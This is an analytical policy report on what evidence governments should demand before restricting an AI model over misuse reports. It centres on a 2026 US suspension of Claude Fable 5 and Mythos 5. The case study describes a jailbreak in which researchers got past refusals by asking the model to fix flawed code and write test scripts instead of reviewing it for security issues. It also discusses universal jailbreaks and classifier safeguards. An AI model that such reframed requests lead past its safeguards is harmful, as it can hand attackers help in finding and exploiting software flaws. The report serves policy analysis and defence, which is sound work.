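# What proof should governments require before restricting an AI model over reported misuse?

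## The decision a government faces when misuse is reported

Companies release AI models without knowing everything that people will be able to do with them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers should respond to incidents after release, gives several reasons: methods for testing models before release are immature, some kinds of misuse appear only when real users and real computer systems interact with a model, and users keep finding ways to extend a model's abilities long after its launch. Dangerous uses can therefore be discovered after many people already depend on the model, and whoever finds one may report it to a government.

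A misuse report tells a government that a deployed model (one that customers or the public can already use) can help people cause serious harm or is already helping them. The official who receives the report can order the provider, the company that runs the model and offers access to it, to restrict it at once. The official can also have someone test the claim first, which may take days, or leave the model alone until better evidence arrives. Acting at once may cut off lawful users over a mistaken report, but if the report is true, waiting gives attackers more time. The official must usually decide using evidence that someone else gathered, and the provider, which knows the model best, earns money from keeping it available.

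On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the company Anthropic, after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's protections. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS.

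### What a misuse report claims

Developers safeguard their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests. Many also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look harmful, and they monitor past use for patterns of abuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Some weakness of this kind is probably unavoidable because, as CNAS explains, a model learns from examples where to stop answering, and no set of examples fixes that boundary perfectly. Developers can compensate by blocking many harmless requests along with the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". It complicates judging a report, because a jailbreak that reaches only into the margin defeats the safeguards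 but gives the user something the developer never thought dangerous.

Reports of misuse often conflate three claims: that people can bypass the safeguards, that the bypass gives them a capability gain (help beyond what other available tools offer), and that someone is causing harm with the model now. Each claim needs its own evidence, and different parties tend to hold that evidence.

A bypass is the easiest thing to prove, because the reporter can demonstrate it, but it is also the least informative. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The effort required varied, and finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took forty times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. According to CNAS, the institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.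 A government that required only proof of a bypass could therefore withdraw almost any model at almost any time.

To show a capability gain, someone must compare the model with the other tools available at the time. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a new capability, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it. The two sides in the June 2026 dispute disagreed on this point. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic did not deny the bypass but replied that other public models could find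 the same flaws.

That reply has merit, but a government should not always accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, says that small increases in risk can add up across successive releases even when each looks acceptable compared with what came before. A provider that always compares its model with recent competitors may therefore never find a worrying increase.

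Evidence of actual harm comes from victims, investigators and the provider's own records of use. AAP (2026), in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, reported a finding that criminals actively use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Such a general finding does not show which model they used or whether it made a difference to the attacks. The provider's records can also be ambiguous, because a company checking its own software for flaws and a thief looking for a way in may type the same request.

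These claims do not each depend on the one before. A criminal can do harm without a jailbreak, using a model that is working as its developer intended. A criminal can also use a model for something a dozen others would do equally well, and withdrawing it would then mostly send the criminal to another model. A jailbreak with a large capability gain may justify action before anyone has suffered harm.

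### How strong the evidence must be

A standard of proof is how confident a decision-maker must be in a factual conclusion before acting on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) ranks the standards of American criminal law and puts a hunch, which justifies nothing, below all of them. In one of its examples, a police officer at an airport stopped two travellers who carried similar bags and seemed to be hiding that they knew each other. The Supreme Court held that the officer lacked grounds for the stop even though the travellers had cocaine, so the officer's being right did not make up for the lack of evidence beforehand.

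Regulatory laws use their own wording, which corresponds only loosely to the standards in criminal law. "Reason to suspect" is close to reasonable suspicion, and "reasonable cause to believe" is close to probable cause. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 American judges expressed several standards as percentages. The table gives their averages, from the weakest standard to the strongest.

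| Standard | What the decision-maker needs | Plain example | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to suspect | Specific facts that point to a problem, beyond a hunch | An officer pats down a person's outer clothing for a weapon | 42% |
| Reasonable cause to believe | A fair probability, which may be under one half | An officer finds cocaine in a car and arrests all three occupants | 50% |
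| Substantial evidence | Enough relevant evidence for a reasonable mind to accept the conclusion | An official refuses a disability benefit on the strength of an expert's testimony about available jobs | Not in the survey |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | One business wins a claim for money against another | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | High probability | A court ends a parent's rights over a child | 73% |

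Criminal conviction needs more again, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which the judges put at 90%.

The judges disagreed most about the weaker standards. The standard deviation of their answers was 22.5 percentage points for reasonable suspicion and 16.6 for probable cause, compared with 5.4 for preponderance. The judges came from training conferences, so they are not a representative sample. Their disagreement still matters here because an official with only hours to decide will usually be applying one of the weaker standards. Two honest officials could apply "reasonable cause to believe" to the same misuse report and reach opposite conclusions.

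Substantial evidence is hard to place on the scale. Nolo, a legal publisher, puts it between probable cause and preponderance, but courts mostly use it to review decisions that agencies have already made, and they leave a finding in place if the record adequately supports it. In a disability case, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a finding even though the official had not discussed a scan that the claimant believed contradicted it. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that an expert's testimony could qualify as substantial evidence even though the expert refused to hand over the private survey data behind it. Benefit claims differ greatly from disputes over AI models, but people who report a jailbreak often have good reason to keep the method secret, and the ruling suggests that secrecy alone need not make their evidence worthless in court.

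The seriousness of the feared harm is separate from the standard of proof, but the two are easy to confuse because less evidence seems necessary when the danger sounds worse. Britain's highest court addressed this problem in *Re B*, a 2008 child protection case. The test for the facts was the simple balance of probabilities (the British name for preponderance). According to New Law Journal (2008)'s summary of Baroness Hale's judgment, neither the gravity of the allegation nor the gravity of the consequences changed that test. Courts could still consider how common such events are as part of the evidence. The judges also held that only a proven past event can establish a likelihood of future harm, according to Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008).

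By this reasoning, claims in a misuse report that look alike can need different amounts of evidence to meet the same standard. Jailbreaks are common, so modest evidence can make it more likely than not that a newly reported one is real. Models that can do what no other tool can do are rarer, so it will take more evidence to show that a model is one of them.

The stakes should influence which standard of proof the law sets. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes the principle that a more harmful error calls for a higher standard, which is why imprisoning someone requires more proof than holding them liable for a debt. With AI models, this principle supports both a higher and a lower standard, because a wrongful restriction and a missed attack can each do serious harm. A legislature could sensibly let an agency act on mere suspicion when the feared harm is an epidemic and demand more when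 it is petty fraud. But an official whose power requires reasonable cause cannot change that standard, or treat an allegation as well supported because it is frightening.

The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a government and a provider test a reported jailbreak for two days and the results point equally both ways. Under the same standard of proof, the model stays available if the government has the burden, but is withdrawn if the provider must show that it is safe. There is rarely much evidence on either side in an emergency, so the burden alone may decide the case. The burden must also be possible to meet. Providers can't prove that their models are immune to jailbreaks, but they can often show that a particular jailbreak gives no more help than other tools do.

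### What a government can restrict

Between leaving a model alone and withdrawing it there is a wide range of measures. O'Brien and colleagues drew up a list for developers, and a government can ask for or order most of the same things. From the lightest to the heaviest, with some overlap, they run roughly as follows:

- Ask the provider to investigate and to repair the safeguards voluntarily.
- Cap how often people can use the model, for instance by limiting prompts per hour.
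- Block one function, such as a category of output, web browsing or the use of outside software.
- Bar particular users, or admit only those whose identity the provider has verified.
- Forbid certain uses, such as applications where a failure would endanger people.
- Withdraw the model entirely, perhaps until an independent reviewer approves its return.

The European Union's AI Act builds some of this gradation into law. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may open a structured dialogue with a provider and make its promises of mitigation binding. The Commission may also ask the provider to take mitigation measures, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

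The restriction should match what the evidence shows. If investigators have traced harm to a few accounts, blocking those accounts deals with it. Filtering outputs suits content that is dangerous in itself, such as a design for a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues recommend usage caps when the danger comes from volume, as with mass-produced misinformation. In one of their scenarios, a company brings back a cap on prompts but exempts emergency services. In another, attackers are defeating the company's filters faster than it can fix them. The company considers keeping the model open to approved customers, but realises that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and shuts the model down for everyone.

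Full withdrawal is sometimes right, but it does more harm the more widely the model is used. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. Withdrawing a model that thousands of products rely on breaks those products, and O'Brien and colleagues think it could lead to deaths in some industries.

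A narrow order can also have broad effects. The June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Before restricting one class of users, an official needs to know whether the provider can identify those users.

### Hosted models and published weights

All of these measures assume that the provider still controls the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the provider owns or rents, and users reach it through a website, an app or a software connection. The provider can change it for every user at once, see how people use it, and switch it off. Switching it off is reversible because the model still exists. The provider can restore access when the government lifts the restriction, as Anthropic did on 1 July 2026, although users do not recover the work they lost in the meantime.

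Other developers publish their model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a developer can update, restrict or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight one. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, which hinders casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Determined ones can find a copy elsewhere or keep the one they have. The developer cannot make anyone install a fix, and people with the weights can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. The developer also cannot see how people use the model, which makes a claim of actual harm much harder to confirm.

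A government that learns of a danger after a model's weights are published can still put pressure on download sites and on the cloud companies that run such models for customers. It can also help likely targets protect themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls these ecosystem-level responses and treats them as the options left once a model has been released and can't be recalled.

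Published weights also limit what a government can achieve by restricting hosted models. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. Withdrawing a hosted model may therefore keep a dangerous ability out of general reach for some months, which helps if defenders use the time to repair the systems at risk.

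For open-weight models, evidence is most useful before the weights are published. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds at that point than for hosted models, and a staged release when the risk is uncertain. Their example is GLM-5.3, whose Chinese developer, Z.AI, helped write the framework. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, and Z.AI then offered wider access through a hosted service. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, so until then it could still have withheld them.

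## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about a day after Amazon told it of a jailbreak. Most of what is publicly known about that day comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, whose accounts conflict on several points, including how much the government had checked before it acted.

### Distrust before the release

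Anthropic gave a first version of Mythos to outside organisations in April 2026. The model could find unknown software flaws and combine them into complete attacks without human help. Anthropic therefore limited it to organisations that would use it to repair their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The first 12 partners were American technology and financial firms (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026), and Anthropic added about 40 more in consultation with US security agencies. Officials later approved Anthropic's list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad.

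Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, which relays a Washington Post story, says that Anthropic did not name them for several days and that the administration began to consider export controls. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the Post belongs to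 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman.

Anthropic was also fighting the Defense Department in court. The department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought contract terms ruling out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. So before they had any report of a flaw in Fable's safeguards, some officials already distrusted Anthropic and favoured the measure they would later use.

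### The release and Amazon's finding

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, with classifiers that pass risky requests about hacking or biology to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

The US government already knew something about Fable's safeguards before it ordered the suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the release date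 several times and met no objection. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that called for a voluntary review of such models before release. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* notes that Anthropic released Fable before that review process existed.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable within days of the launch. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the fullest public description of their work. Its author, the security expert Katie Moussouris, read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused when asked to review the code for security issues, but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts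 that test whether the fixes work.

Programmers ask models to fix code every day, but the same request can also help an attacker. The model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the request to find weak points, as Kahn explains in *‘Fix this code’* (2026). A script that tests the repair can also help an attacker, because the obvious test is to try to trigger the flaw.

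Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found. The finding reached the government on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to White House officials. Herrera and Nolan cite two sources familiar with Amazon who said that the call was about something else and that the officials sent Jassy on to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos because attacks using it could endanger the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

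*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a Politico report (Cai and Haslett, 2026), cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who gave a different origin for the claim, saying that the company was answering a government request for feedback. Either way, officials now had a claim from a technically capable company, but Amazon's interests were hard to untangle because it was Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor.

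Amazon shared its report with officials that night, according to Axios, and at least five other companies contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios did not name these companies or describe what they reported. They may have tested Fable themselves, which would have made the case much stronger, or they may only have passed on their worries.

### The calls and the letter of 12 June

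On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". The NSA's experts may have repeated the test on Fable, or they may only have read the report and found it plausible.

Officials then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two of them told Politico that his staff said he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic flatly denied. A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon, that he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic had offered other leaders in the meantime. He then held three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce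 Secretary Howard Lutnick. They wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Amodei replied that the bypass was specific and less risky than a broad jailbreak. During one call, Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to the Politico reporting that Nolan relays in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

Accounts differ on when the government set a deadline. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the formal letter, but The Decoder reports that it came with the letter. If the government set the deadline in the call, it passed at about 2:30 pm, and the government waited almost three more hours before issuing an order. If the deadline came with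 the letter, Anthropic had until shortly before 7 pm and missed it by up to three hours. The earlier deadline seems more likely, although Axios and Fortune may have relied on the same person.

Officials say they spent longer trying to persuade Anthropic. One told Axios that the administration had spoken with the company for hours early on Friday. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a senior White House official told Politico export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Under either account, officials could have spoken with other Anthropic staff before Amodei joined. The company's side maintains that the government had given no earlier sign of a national security concern.

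Anthropic said it received the letter at 5:21 pm. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. A Bloomberg story in News Times (2026) reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. But *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reported that the same letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Both reports could be accurate if Lutnick named the kind of danger the law covers but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details.

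The letter restricted only foreign nationals, but a US official later described the wider shutdown as intended. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the official says that Lutnick had phoned Amodei, at Trump's direction, to warn him of the letter. Amodei realised that it would force the models offline and called back that night, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. By about 10 pm users had lost access.

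### The government's case

David Sacks, by then a White House adviser, gave the administration's side on X the next day, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner whom both the government and Anthropic trusted had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the guardrails or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks said the government then issued the order reluctantly and wanted Fable back on the market once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

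Sacks also wrote that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a bypass that let people operate one minor. Other officials blamed the company's attitude. A senior official spoke of its "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

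An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government. This offers an answer to the objection that the government had no reason to single out one model when every model can be jailbroken. On this view, how much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do, and there was good evidence that Mythos was unusually capable. Kahn notes that it was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

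Officials could reasonably fear that whoever had found one gap in Fable's safeguards might soon find a wider one, and nobody could disprove that in an afternoon. But that fear concerned a future jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had obtained repairs and test scripts, which fell far short of the chained, autonomous attacks that set Mythos apart. Officials could infer from Anthropic's refusal how the company might handle the next report, but not how dangerous this one was.

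The administration may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report, attributes this claim to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Semafor could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials never raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Gizmodo suggests that the suspicion goes back to the South Korean company on the Glasswing list, in which case Anthropic had already ended that company's access. Concern about who was using Mythos would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never open to the public. It would have been a reason to check the list of partners, but it is weak evidence about whether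 Fable's safeguards were adequate.

### Anthropic's case and the outside experts

In a statement published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak. The company said it had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had also read a report that it believed to be the basis for the order, and judged that other models, including GPT-5.5, matched the abilities shown in the report. It argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this one, no leading developer could release a new model.

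The complaint about verbal evidence is a fair criticism of the procedure, since Anthropic had to guess which document officials were acting on. But the company still had something to test, because Amazon had already told it about the jailbreak. The statement also made the finding sound slightly less serious than it was. According to Moussouris, the researchers had planted some of the flaws in new code, so Fable could not simply have recalled them from public databases. Anthropic did not write until 30 June that Fable had, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

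Moussouris thought the order was badly mistaken. She argued that the prompts worked because they were requests for defence. Defenders need a model that will find a bug, fix it and write a test to confirm the repair, and removing that ability would make the model worse at its most useful security work. She said the same was true of every capable model, including open-weight ones that export controls cannot reach. Her argument depends on her judgement that the technique helps defenders more than attackers, though she did not claim that it was useless to attackers.

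She is well qualified. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and she created the Pentagon's first programme for paying outsiders who report security flaws. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had picked her, and an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", according to Kahn. As a result, the only outside review of the evidence persuaded few of the people who could lift the order, though that view of her has no bearing on what the report contained.

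About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook chief security officer Alex Stamos, asking Lutnick and Cairncross to do so. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but not uniquely good. They said defenders already used GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi for similar code reviews. In their view, the order had therefore taken the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were, as Bracy quotes the letter, "only months behind". They also wanted the government to assess AI risks through an open and scientific process in future. The letter is good evidence of what other tools could do in June 2026. It is much weaker evidence of what Amazon had found because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed.

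### How the models came back

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic had arrived in Washington, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Herrera and Nolan write that officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

The talks resumed and became more technical, and Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown took a larger part. The US official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic came to the talks wanting to prove it had already solved the problem. CAISI, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, and the NSA examined Anthropic's changes and told the company they weren't good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and the agency heads gradually approved them.

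Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the danger of the models reaching the wrong hands) and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* adds that the exemption covered their foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Fable stayed offline. Officials therefore restored the version with fewer safeguards before the heavily guarded one, which makes sense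 if they cared most about knowing who the users were.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic made commitments in return. It would tell the government when it saw people using its models maliciously, search for security risks and deal with any it found, and contribute to standards for later models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters story published by techpartner.news.

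Anthropic published a longer list of promises. It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners can test both before a broad release. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It will supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other companies on a shared security standard and on its draft scale for grading jailbreaks. Neither list requires Anthropic to make Fable impossible to jailbreak, so the government settled for less than it had reportedly demanded two weeks earlier.

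Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

### What the later tests found

During the suspension, Anthropic ran the comparison central to the dispute by giving other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the one demonstration of an exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

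The result is strong evidence that this jailbreak, as Amazon reported it, gave attackers little new capability. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in that result, but a government could easily repeat them because most of the models were on public sale. The tests do not show how far a determined attacker could have extended the technique. Anthropic had already made a rough version of the comparison, using GPT-5.5, by the night of 12 June. This matters for an official facing a similar report because it shows that testing for capability gain can begin within hours.

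Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris was wrong to predict that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but she correctly predicted that trying would weaken the model for defenders.

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it seems to conflict with the US official's statement that CAISI had found the first changes inadequate. Both accounts can be true, because safeguards may be stronger than those on any other model and still fall short of what an agency wants for a model this capable.

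### Congress asks for the evidence

On 18 June, while both models were still offline, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published it as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what standards, criteria and "evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied. They also asked for the factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk of military intelligence use, the technical evaluations behind that finding, and the names of the bodies that had prepared those evaluations. Other questions were whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had measured them all against the same standard.

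Several questions concerned fairness to the provider. The members asked when the government first raised its concerns, whether it had sought a voluntary pause, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to correct the problem. They also asked what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide. The remaining questions were mainly about the order's legal basis. The members requested a reply by 26 June and offered to hear classified material in private.

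Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the bureau that administers export controls, took questions about the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's approach to the White House when Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members pressed him on whether BIS had made its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department, and that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models. He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that an is-informed letter did not require one.

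Kessler's testimony partly explained who evaluated the models, but not what they found, how sure they were or whether they compared Fable with anything else. An evaluation of "the dissemination of the model" might be broader than a test of Amazon's jailbreak. For example, CAISI could have assessed Mythos's hacking abilities weeks earlier, and officials could have relied on that work once they heard that the safeguards had a gap. That would be a reasonable basis for concern, but it would not show that this gap exposed those abilities.

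### What remains in dispute

The largest uncertainty is what the government had verified by 5:21 pm on 12 June. Kessler cites an independent assessment, the White House official quoted by Politico cites the NSA, and the official who spoke to Axios in July said that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. None of them says when the jailbreak was tested or what the test showed. If the NSA reproduced Amazon's result on Friday morning, officials had solid proof of a bypass before they acted. If the tests came during the talks that followed, officials based the order on Amazon's word and what they already believed about Mythos.

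It is also unclear whether officials had evidence beyond Amazon's report. Anthropic and Moussouris judged the order by the one document they had seen. The five other companies may have supplied more evidence, and officials may also have had intelligence about China, which they would have had reason to keep secret.

The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Sacks says it did, while Anthropic's side says the demand came without warning or detail. The repair that eventually satisfied the government took more than two weeks and at least one failed attempt, so Anthropic could not have delivered it on the afternoon of 12 June. It could have taken Fable offline while it worked on the repair, but chose not to until the letter came.

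## Judging who made the report and why

Most misuse reports will come from people who stand to gain something, because few people test someone else's AI model closely without a reason. A tester may compete with the provider, sell its model, own its shares or make a career of finding flaws. An official who ignored all reports from such people would miss most of the useful warnings. Amazon's report on Fable 5 in June 2026 is a hard case because Amazon had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to harm it.

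### How a report can mislead

A report can be false because the reporter made it up, altered the evidence or made an honest mistake. For example, a researcher might see a model write what looks like a working attack and report it without running the code. Exaggeration is harder to spot because it usually starts from something real, such as a bypass that works exactly as described but gives an attacker far less help than the reporter suggests. A reporter can also time an accurate report to do damage. A rival might find a flaw in March and keep quiet until the provider's next launch in June.

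Repeating the test will expose an invented result and most honest mistakes, but an official can only detect exaggeration by comparing the model with other tools. The official can also ask when the reporter found the flaw and whom they told. Waiting a long time to tell anyone counts against the reporter's good faith, but it doesn't make the flaw less dangerous. The delay may make the problem more urgent, because other people have had more time to find the flaw.

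A person's motive for reporting misuse affects what they look for and choose to mention, but not how the model behaves. A rival with money may test a model harder than any neutral body would. It also has good reason to prefer a true accusation to a false one, because a true one will hold up when checked. Motive does affect how much an official can learn from the mere fact that someone complained. If a company complains about everything its competitor launches, another complaint is, by itself, weak evidence of a problem.

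### Amazon's interests

Amazon is unlikely to have invented a flaw in Claude, because it had a lot to lose from a shutdown. Herrera and Nolan put its investment in Anthropic at $13 billion or more. In April 2026 Amazon announced that it might invest up to $20 billion more. It said that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, and that over 100,000 customers were running Claude there. Amazon also used Claude in its own products and was among the first Glasswing partners.

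Amazon also had something to gain. It makes its own Nova models, and in February OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The two companies also expanded OpenAI's contract for Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years. Customers who gave up on Claude might therefore have kept paying Amazon for something else. Outsiders can't tell whether Amazon would have gained or lost overall.

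Amazon may also have worried about blame. If it had kept quiet about a jailbreak its researchers found in a product it sold, and attackers had then used that jailbreak, Amazon would have had to explain its silence. A company with that worry will tend to report early and leave others to judge how serious the problem is. Its report may be honest and still arrive before anyone has compared the model with competing models.

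Amazon's conduct is a better guide to its good faith than its investments are. It told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly, and it can't have held the finding back for long, because its researchers had only had Fable since 9 June. Jassy's warning to Bessent also covered every leading company's models, which makes it less likely that he meant to single out one rival. That last detail comes from people familiar with Amazon, who had reasons to present the company well.

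If the government asked Amazon for feedback, as one of Politico's sources said, judging the report depends less on Amazon's motives and more on what officials chose to ask. Nearly every model has a jailbreak, so officials who ask about one company's model will hear about flaws in that model. In the public statement Nolan quotes, Amazon did not say whether officials had asked. It said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

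Officials can have interests too. The White House relied on the NSA to review Amazon's findings, although the NSA had reportedly already wanted export controls on Anthropic. Its experts may well have been right, but a reviewer with no earlier position would have been more convincing.

### Interested complaints in other fields

In 2019 an investment adviser named Brian Sparks asked NHTSA, the US road safety agency, to recall every Tesla built since 2013 because he believed the cars could accelerate on their own. He had also bet that Tesla's share price would fall, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims*. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Pushes Back on Call for Probe; Denies Unintended Acceleration in Vehicles* (2020) reported that Tesla called the petition "completely false" and pointed out that it came from a short seller.

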